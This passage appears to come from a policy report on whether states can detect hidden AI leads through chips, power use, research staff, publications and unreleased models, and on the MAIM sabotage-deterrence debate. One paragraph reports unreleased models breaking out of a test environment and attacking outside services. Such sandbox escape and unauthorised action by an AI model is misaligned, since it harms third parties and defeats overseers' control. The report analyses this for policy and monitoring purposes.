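The importance of such a site depends on its size. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training run in the 145 days calculated earlier, but one with 10,000 would take about four years, or two years in a faster 8-bit number format. The smaller site could still repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in under ten days. A hidden site at the lower end of the range could therefore support a lead that came from better methods, but would be unlikely to produce one through computing power alone.

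A fixed limit in megawatts will also correspond to more computing over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. If that continues, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 25,600 in two years.

Developers can also divide a training run among several data centers, as Google did with its first Gemini models, so an undetected run could use more computing power than the largest site that could escape notice. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use could expose a site with 5,000 H100s, which would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings, though they recommend doing both.

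### What a power company can see

An electricity company can detect much smaller loads than a satellite can, because it measures its customers' power use. The smallest case in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) is a group of 16 H100 chips, the most that one proposed treaty would allow without registration. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes.

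Utilities already look for loads of this size. Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of that load. In 2018 a utility in Washington State watched for sustained jumps in electricity use and found people mining cryptocurrency at home.

British Columbia provides the best test, because the people involved were stealing the power and did not want anyone to notice. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were taking about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 such sites at the peak, which gives each an average of

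$$\frac{850{,}000{,}000\text{ kilowatt-hours}}{8{,}760\text{ hours}\times 4{,}000}\approx 24\text{ kilowatts}$$

That is close to the load of 16 H100s. The province's utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on the customers' meters, using readings from about 9,000 devices. If more power entered an area than the meters recorded, someone was probably stealing it. BC Hydro eventually cut annual theft by more than 80 percent. Unlike the CIA economists who studied the Urals, it could measure both totals.

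AI chips that are training a model run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing. The load factor, which is average power divided by peak power, is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a group of chips in constant use. In one set of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only 6 with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

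That set was not a representative sample, but if the same proportion held for the roughly 492,000 American commercial buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. A simulation of the national building stock instead implies fewer than ten. Inspectors could manage either number, but the difference shows how uncertain the false positive rate is.

Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, twice the estimate for Grok 4, in two years. They would draw about 32 megawatts, well above the minimum that satellites can detect. The paper proposes physical inspections for smaller groups of chips that grid data alone would not single out. In many of its scenarios, the number of inspections needed is similar to the roughly 30,000 that American workplace safety inspectors carry out each year.

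A large, steady electrical load does not prove that a site is an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run continuously, and that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A utility could tell an inspector which buildings to visit, but the inspector would still have to look inside to confirm that they are used for AI.

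A data center's power use rises and falls about once a second while its chips train a model, so a meter that takes at least two readings a second could help show whether a declared data center is training one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but only in simulated data.

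Both kinds of monitoring need access that a rival government would not normally have. Parshall's results apply to a country monitoring its own grid with measurements it can trust, and they don't cover power generated off the grid. An outside observer would be in a position more like that of Charles Reeves, whose estimate for the Urals uranium plant had a margin of error of 150 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 H100s would use.

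## Staff movements and unpublished research at AI laboratories

A lead in AI that came from a better method might not show up in chip purchases or power use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 on less than eight H100-equivalents. Scher considers a group of chips that small effectively undetectable. An observer could instead watch researchers and what they publish, as Flerov did when he noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped.

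Flerov inferred that a secret atomic bomb program existed when fission research disappeared from scientific journals. The same inference would fail on AI today, because the leading companies withhold their most valuable research whether or not they are hiding a lead. Tracking individual researchers can reveal more, but a secret project may need too few of them for outsiders to notice. Some of the most revealing evidence has come from insiders who talked to journalists.

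### From the GPT-3 paper to selective publication

In 2020 OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper gives the model's size as 175 billion parameters and its training data as 300 billion tokens, and it lists the collections of text used. Any reader could calculate that training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, using the rule applied earlier to DeepSeek's V3 of six operations per parameter per token. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training compute, citing competition as well as safety.

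Other developers have also become less open. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual survey of AI. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models.

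Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an index that scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new scoring criteria and four added companies, which all scored in the bottom half. But some companies clearly disclosed less. Meta, for example, published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

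Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says the company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

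According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers that revealed weaknesses in other companies' systems, and some scientists left because they could not publish. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research.

AI laboratories still publish many papers. Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026) reports that Google presented more than 95 papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five* counts 137 papers there from Alibaba, 130 from Shanghai AI Lab and 124 from ByteDance. Chinese institutions had about 5,000 papers in total and American ones 3,785. The counts may treat joint papers differently, so small gaps between companies mean little.

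Even exact publication totals would be a poor guide to which companies are ahead. ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, a Georgetown University database, ranks companies by number of AI publications. In December 2024 its top ten included IBM, Samsung and Intel, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Yet OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other developer in Stanford HAI's count.

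### How much a silence tells

Physicists in the 1930s normally published their results quickly, so Flerov had good reason to find their later silence strange. AI companies have a commercial reason to withhold research whether or not they have a hidden lead. Suppose a company with a hidden lead would withhold its main methods 95 percent of the time, and a company without one would do so 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for withholding is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. An observer who initially put the chance of a hidden lead at 10 percent would raise it only to 10.5 percent.

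Silence on one topic would be stronger evidence of a hidden lead if the laboratory kept publishing on other subjects and its rivals kept publishing on that one. Suppose such a gap has a probability of 40 percent if the laboratory has a hidden lead in the topic and 5 percent if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 8, which raises a 10 percent estimate of a hidden lead to 47 percent. The 5 percent figure may be too low for generative AI, since DeepMind's embargo applies to that field.

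Gaps this narrow are also hard to establish because the paper counts are small. If a laboratory averages three papers on a topic at each conference, and the number varies at random, it will have none about 5 percent of the time. If it averages one, it will have none 37 percent of the time. An observer who watched 50 topics at 20 laboratories would have 1,000 combinations to check, and even at an average of three papers each, chance alone would produce about 50 gaps per conference. Flerov largely avoided this problem because he already had one topic in mind when he went to the library, and he found that every American laboratory had stopped publishing on it.

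A six-month embargo adds a delay, since papers missing from one conference may simply appear at a later one.

An observer could also follow one team. In July 2026 a Financial Times analysis of job moves at Google DeepMind found that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors, who had worked on predicting the shapes of proteins, had changed assignments within a year. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* summarizes the analysis. Someone who knew only that these scientists had stopped publishing on proteins might have suspected a secret biology project. The newspaper, which also had sources familiar with the matter, described the moves as part of an overhaul of Google's research strategy.

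A whole country's withdrawal from open research would be easier to measure. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight found that 141 of the papers involved American and Chinese laboratories working together, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, which is within the range of chance. A sudden drop to almost zero would not be due to chance, but new visa or security rules could cause it as easily as a secret program could.

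### Job notices, profiles and passports

Companies that keep their research private still have to advertise for staff. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the openings at leading AI companies in early March 2026. OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device, and the descriptions pointed to a battery-powered portable product with a camera and its own AI chip. It had another 21 roles in chip development, while Anthropic had none. DeepMind's postings suggested that it was building a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

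Companies include such details in job notices because vague notices may attract the wrong applicants. An Anthropic spokesperson gave this reason in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) for naming specific harms in the company's safety job titles.

Job notices are better evidence of a new line of business than of progress in an existing one. OpenAI's 21 chip roles were 3 percent of its openings, which implies a total of about 700. Only 7 percent, or roughly 50, were in research. Denain and Hutcheson caution that one notice may lead to one hire, ten or none. A company with a hidden lead in language models would need the same kinds of specialists as before, so its notices might not change. Observers can still check for sudden changes, because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's openings.

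Professional profiles show who already works at a company, but their coverage is uneven. ETO's tracker uses workforce data from Revelio Labs, a firm that relies heavily on online profiles. These are its apparent totals for three American and three Chinese companies:

| Company | AI publications | AI staff counted | Publications per person counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 11,213 | 5,924 | 1.9 |
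| Microsoft | 10,706 | 5,598 | 1.9 |
| Meta | 3,032 | 1,902 | 1.6 |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 1,010 | 4.9 |
| Huawei | 4,892 | 991 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba | 4,316 | 409 | 10.6 |

Alibaba's researchers appear more than five times as productive as Alphabet's, probably because many of them have no profile on the sites that Western data firms search. An American observer who tracked AI staff this way would miss a much larger share of them in China than in the United States.

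Travel restrictions are another possible sign of a hidden program. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Advice to a whole field shows that officials consider its knowledge valuable, but it doesn't identify which company is hiding something. DeepSeek's owner reportedly also held some employees' passports, which was more specific, but by then the R1 model had already made DeepSeek famous. A similar restriction at a little-known company would be much better evidence.

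### How few people a project may need

Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to the most advanced AI. The figure could be as low as a few thousand if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it includes every software engineer.

Few people could lead the development of a leading AI model. A note to *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty to restrict AI research, cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, who ran Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence. Luan estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous computing budget to develop such a model.

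Luan was describing a pool of experts, not the size of a team. If 50 of those experts left their jobs and stopped appearing in public, their colleagues would notice. But a company that already employed a dozen of them could assign all twelve to a secret project without anyone changing employer. They could keep speaking at conferences, as Heisenberg kept teaching while he worked on reactors.

Less prominent recruits would be harder to spot. Suppose there are 30,000 relevant researchers and one in ten changes jobs each year. A secret project that hired 150 of them in a year would add only 5 percent to the 3,000 ordinary moves.

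### China's secret lithography project

A project in Shenzhen is a recent test of how well outsiders can detect secret recruitment. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed that Chinese scientists had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a type only ASML had been able to make. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and was producing extreme ultraviolet light, but had not yet made a working chip. It was part of a six-year national effort to make advanced chips, in which Huawei helped coordinate companies and institutes with thousands of engineers.

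The team in Shenzhen included former ASML engineers. One received an ID card with a false name along with his signing bonus, and at work he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei kept its semiconductor teams isolated from one another, and team members often slept on site during the working week.

Many of the recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. Retirement is an ordinary reason to leave a job, so an observer would have learned little from their departures. European privacy laws also limited how far ASML could track former employees.

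The effort still left public traces. From 2019, China offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. In March 2025, an optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light sources, had joined an institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight light-source patents in 18 months.

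An observer could tell from these traces that China was working on the technology and could name some of the institutes involved. But China's ambition to make its own advanced chips was already public, and none of the traces showed that a prototype existed. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. He could still be right about commercial production, since ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips for sale. People close to the Chinese project consider 2030 a realistic date for working chips.

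Reuters learned of the prototype from two people who knew about the project, several months after its completion. Chinese authorities did not comment, so the account rests largely on anonymous sources, though a second person independently confirmed the false identity cards. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher who suggested that the case was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Dutch intelligence had warned in April that China was recruiting Western scientists and technology workers, but such a general warning would not have identified the project.

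### The chance that someone talks

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of n people independently has a probability p of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each person on a project independently has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, exposure within a year is almost certain with 3,000 people, 53 percent likely with 150, and about 10 percent likely with 20. Dividing the staff into isolated teams reduces the number who know enough to expose the whole project.

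The chance that any one employee will expose a secret program in a given year, p, probably varies enormously between countries. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, operated from the mid-1970s, and Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, put its total staff at about 30,000. If it employed that many people throughout those 14 years, there was one such disclosure in 420,000 person-years. At the same rate, a project of 150 people would have about a 0.04 percent chance of exposure each year.

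Employees of American AI companies talk far more readily. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three current DeepMind employees and one former employee described tensions inside the laboratory, which had also missed release dates for a new model. But people may be more willing to complain about their employer than to reveal how its best model works.

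### Whistleblowers, interviews and privacy

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Such a halt would ban some research as well as limit chips, so Scher's paper lists 28 ways for governments to check that nobody is continuing the research in secret. Eight are aimed at covert projects, and Scher ranks whistleblowers first after informally weighing benefits and drawbacks.

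The proposals for whistleblowers would make insiders more likely to report a hidden program. One model is an American program for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These incentives would work best under a treaty. Without one, having a hidden lead is not an offense, so an employee who revealed it might only be leaking a trade secret. IFP recommends strengthening whistleblower protections in American law without waiting for a treaty, and collecting better intelligence on foreign AI development.

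Under Scher's proposals, intelligence agencies could also search financial records for hiring and chip rentals, and undercover officers could pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who was willing to join. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical facilities. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but it could also discourage honest answers if that government was running the secret project.

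The convention also lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power, so it is uncertain how well a similar rule for AI would work.

Lie detectors would have a severe problem with false positives. Suppose inspectors tested 30,000 researchers, of whom 30 belonged to a secret project, and the test caught 80 percent of liars but wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest people. It would flag 24 members of the project and 2,997 other people, so less than 1 percent of those flagged would belong to it. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

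Many of these measures would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong. *Article IX* would allow monitoring of the employment and whereabouts of researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in related areas. By Scher's estimate of the field, this could cover tens of thousands of people. Scher also considers having declared AI organizations install monitoring software on work devices and use secure offices where personal phones are not allowed. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher regards whistleblower channels as among the least invasive options. Automated checks could limit how much private material human inspectors see.

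Staff may also become a weaker source of evidence as AI systems take over more of the research. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people, but that the systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. A hidden project that relied on AI systems would need fewer employees, leaving fewer people who could be tracked or might talk.

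## Unreleased AI models and the dispute over whether rivals can see a lead

AI companies usually test new models internally before releasing them, so the best model at any moment may be one the public has never used. Since 2025, outsiders have learned of several such models from announcements, a leak and published mathematics. Where the dates are known, they found out within about two months.

The length of that delay matters for a proposal that states should threaten to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead, to deter each other from seizing a decisive lead. The threat works only if rivals can tell who is ahead, and researchers disagree about whether they can.

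### How outsiders learned of three models

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Simon Willison, a programmer who reproduced the announcement on his blog, reports that the model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

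Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* names three people on OpenAI's IMO team. One of them, Alexander Wei, says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the final push took perhaps a couple of months, so the finished system had probably existed for two months at most. Three employees changing priorities for two months would not show up in job postings or headcount.

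The model did not give OpenAI much of a lead. Willison also quotes Google's Gemini team, which had a gold-level result from the same contest and was waiting for the organizers' permission to publish it. Someone who read only OpenAI's announcement could have overestimated the company's lead.

Anthropic revealed the existence of its Claude Mythos model by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that two security researchers separately found a draft announcement of the model among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Fortune told the company about the exposed files on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing the model with selected customers.

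Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, later showed that employees had started using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. The public therefore learned of Mythos 30 days after internal use began and 12 days before Anthropic published the system card on 7 April. Rivals who judged Anthropic by its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, would have underestimated the company during those weeks. Extrapolating the trend of its earlier models would not have fully corrected the mistake, because Anthropic found that Mythos had improved faster than that trend.

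The third model became known through a proof. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and credited the proof to an internal research version of Claude. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the proof passed three separate proof-checking programs. Unlike an announcement, in which a company can exaggerate a model's abilities, a proof that anyone can check cannot be faked. The proof shows that the model could do at least this much by December, but not when Anthropic started using it or what else it can do.

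| Model | In internal use | Outsiders learned | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model | by July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Company announcement | Probably two months at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | Leaked draft | 30 days |
| Claude research model | Unknown | 2 December 2026 | Published proof | Unknown |

These delays are a poor guide to how long a determined company could hide a model. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to publicize their results, and the leaked Mythos draft was part of a planned launch. The table also omits any models that companies have kept secret. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone discovered these three models from chip purchases or power use, although an intelligence agency that had done so would probably have kept quiet.

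Using a finished model can also take very little computing. Anthropic had already credited an unreleased research version of Claude with an earlier result in number theory, which took two sessions and 31 million tokens of output. If that model used a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, the output would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single H100 running at a tenth of its maximum speed could perform them in about a week, using too little power for any outside reading to reveal.

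An unreleased model's actions can also reveal that it exists. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an attack gives its victims evidence of what the models can do. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Bills introduced in Congress that summer would require developers to report some incidents and risks involving internal models, but the American government would learn only about American companies this way.

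### What a hidden month is worth

Published estimates of who is ahead mostly compare models that outsiders can test. IFP estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag by around eight months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that by early December the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models.

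Unreleased models could widen or narrow these gaps. If the public gap is three months and the leading company has an unreleased model six weeks ahead of its public one, the true gap is four and a half months. If a Chinese company has an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one, and the American companies have no unreleased model better than their public ones, there is no gap.

Even after a model is released, rivals may not be able to see everything it can do. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers the later launch of Claude Mythos 5 and of Claude Fable 5, a version for general use. The two are identical except that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about subjects such as security and biology, so a rival who tested only Fable 5 would learn little about the abilities that most concern governments.

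### Better methods need less computing

An observer who counted a company's chips perfectly could still misjudge its models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. This is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If C₀ is the compute needed today and h is the halving time, the compute needed after t months is

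$$C(t)=C_0\times 2^{-t/h}$$

Take Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 145 days on 100,000 H100s. The table shows what the same performance would require a year later:

| Halving time | Operations needed | Days on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 145 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 27 | 19,000 |
| 8 months | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 51 | 35,000 |
| 14 months | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 80 | 55,000 |

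At the middle rate, a site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites can find with any reliability, could do the job after about 27 months. It could do so after 17 months at the fastest rate and 47 at the slowest.

The estimate is a rough guide to current models because it ends in 2023 and measures text prediction. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for solving them. IFP notes that people outside the companies still don't have a good understanding of how much reinforcement learning adds.

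A private method can create a hidden lead, but published methods don't by themselves because they help everyone. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 H100s, and one has methods eight months ahead of the other's. At the middle rate, its chips can do as much as 200,000 chips using its rival's methods. To get the same advantage from hardware, it would have to buy and house another 100,000 chips, which outsiders would have a good chance of noticing.

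Uncertainty about how a company divides its chips between training and other uses adds to the error. If outsiders know only that training takes between 10 and 30 percent of the total, their estimate of training compute has a threefold range, even if their chip count is exact. A possible twofold advantage in methods widens the range to sixfold.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can nevertheless watch each other well enough to prevent any of them from seizing control of AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built one might use it to dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger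 everybody.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, states would start with spying and could escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centers. A government that expected this response would have less reason to start a race for dominance.

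The argument depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call the "relative ease" of espionage and sabotage. They note that satellites could easily spot a huge government project in the desert. Burying the data center would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Their argument relies mainly on states hacking staff messages and phones to learn what a project is doing. They also want states to allow inspections so that nobody destroys a data center that only serves consumers.

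The paper's claim about large sites is well supported, since civilian researchers have found many AI data centers in commercial satellite images. Its claim about espionage also has some support. A company that leaves the draft announcement of its most powerful model on a public server is probably not secure against a foreign intelligence service. But the paper also lists surveillance of rival AI projects among its "wicked problems", meaning open-ended problems with no purely technical fix, which fits badly with its suggestion that such spying is easy.

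### Arnold's objection

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold challenges the proposal, arguing that compute, chips and data centers are unreliable guides to progress and that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data may matter just as much. If the United States watched mostly hardware, for example, it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence. It might also miss a powerful new model design because the hardware looked the same as before.

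The rate of algorithmic progress supports Arnold on this point. DeepSeek, the main example in the article, is weaker evidence because the company had already published its methods.

Arnold also thinks the United States would find it harder to spy on AI projects than China would, because American laboratories have lax security and China's government has far more freedom to watch people and organizations at home. Leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly, which partly offsets this disadvantage. If Arnold is right, espionage may be fairly easy for China and hard for the United States, and a deterrent that depends on both sides seeing each other's projects clearly would be lopsided.

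Another objection is that either side might spread false information to make its program look less advanced than it is. A further objection is that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so monitoring could raise tensions.

### Acting on weak evidence

The danger of a false alarm depends on how certain a state would want to be before attacking. Let p be the probability that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, M the cost of failing to stop it, and F the cost of attacking a harmless project. A state that simply minimized its expected losses would attack when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

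$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If leaders think that missing a real lead would be nine times as bad as a mistaken attack, they should attack at any probability above 10 percent. Suppose they start with a 2 percent estimate and then see a large chip purchase that is six times as likely if the rival is racing for dominance. The odds rise from 1:49 to 6:49, a probability of about 11 percent. They would attack despite an 89 percent chance that the project is harmless.

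Real leaders would also weigh retaliation, which raises F, and they could wait for more evidence. But Arnold fears that waiting will seem too risky if a breakthrough could come suddenly. Each side might also decide to act first because it expects the other to strike.

### The reply

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but answer that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it is better for states to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, start with mild responses, and build up inspections over time. Khoja works at the Center for AI Safety, which funds AI Frontiers, the publication that carried both Arnold's article and this reply.

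This is a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race. But it does not show that rivals can see a lead, and it involves conceding much of Arnold's case on that point. Poor visibility is also more dangerous under some policies than others. If a government responds to a false alarm by bombing a data center, it may start a war, whereas improving its cyberdefenses would waste money.

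Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with one critic, David Abecassis, about how much time a rival would have. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Abecassis thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, which would leave time to intervene.

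Outsiders who learned of a recursion after 30 days would have five months left if it took six months, but it would already be over if it took two weeks. Current evidence does not settle how fast a recursion would be. IFP reports that Anthropic's own measurements show faster progress starting with the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

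### A line that rivals can see

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, tests the proposal against general conditions for deterrence. One condition is that the deterring state can detect when a rival crosses the line that would trigger an attack. MIRI argues that fully automated AI research does not meet this condition, because companies hand over research to AI gradually and no single step clearly justifies an attack. IFP cites a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR that AI will be doing more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. A foreign rival would have great difficulty distinguishing 90 percent automation from 99 percent.

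Setting the threshold earlier, at the abilities that would make automation possible, does not solve the problem. Even developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training run. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from stolen messages and other incomplete evidence.

MIRI also finds the demand for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to insist on inspections. But if a state cannot see a violation without inspections, it cannot credibly threaten to punish one. It would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, which is closer to blackmail. The objection is strongest against a threat that depends on seeing one particular activity. Partial evidence from spies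 might still make a rival nervous. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague red lines can deter, as they do for cyberattacks on power grids.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. Outsiders can observe these activities far more easily than a change in research methods. An early line also suits the institute's wider aim of a halt, though MIRI acknowledges that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

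Algorithmic progress makes even this limit hard to maintain. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every eight months, the permitted amount would have to fall by about 65 percent a year to keep that ability out of reach. Within a few years, the limit could drop below the smallest data center that outsiders can reliably find. A ban on publishing or pursuing better methods would slow this progress, but governments would then have to monitor research as well.

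### Watching chips without permission

IFP wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of AI chips and how they use them. It recommends using intercepts, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. It bases this proposal on how American intelligence tracks nuclear material to support the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigations.

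Its purpose differs from MAIM's. IFP was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to prepare ways to slow automated AI research through international cooperation. Any such agreement would need checks on how each country uses its chips. Those checks can cover only declared data centers, so someone has to look for undeclared ones without the country's help.

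The first half of IFP's request, finding large concentrations of chips, is realistic. Public researchers have found few of the sites in China, but intelligence agencies have better satellites, intercepts and spies. Finding out from outside what the chips are being used for is much harder. IFP seems to recognize this, since it separately recommends that the agencies target Chinese laboratories' executives, lead researchers and computer systems.

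Rivals could eventually use cooperative tools to answer some of the same questions with less spying. Meters could record a data center's power use, and inspectors could rerun a small sample of its computations to check what its operator had declared. IFP considers none of these tools mature and says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide are working on them.
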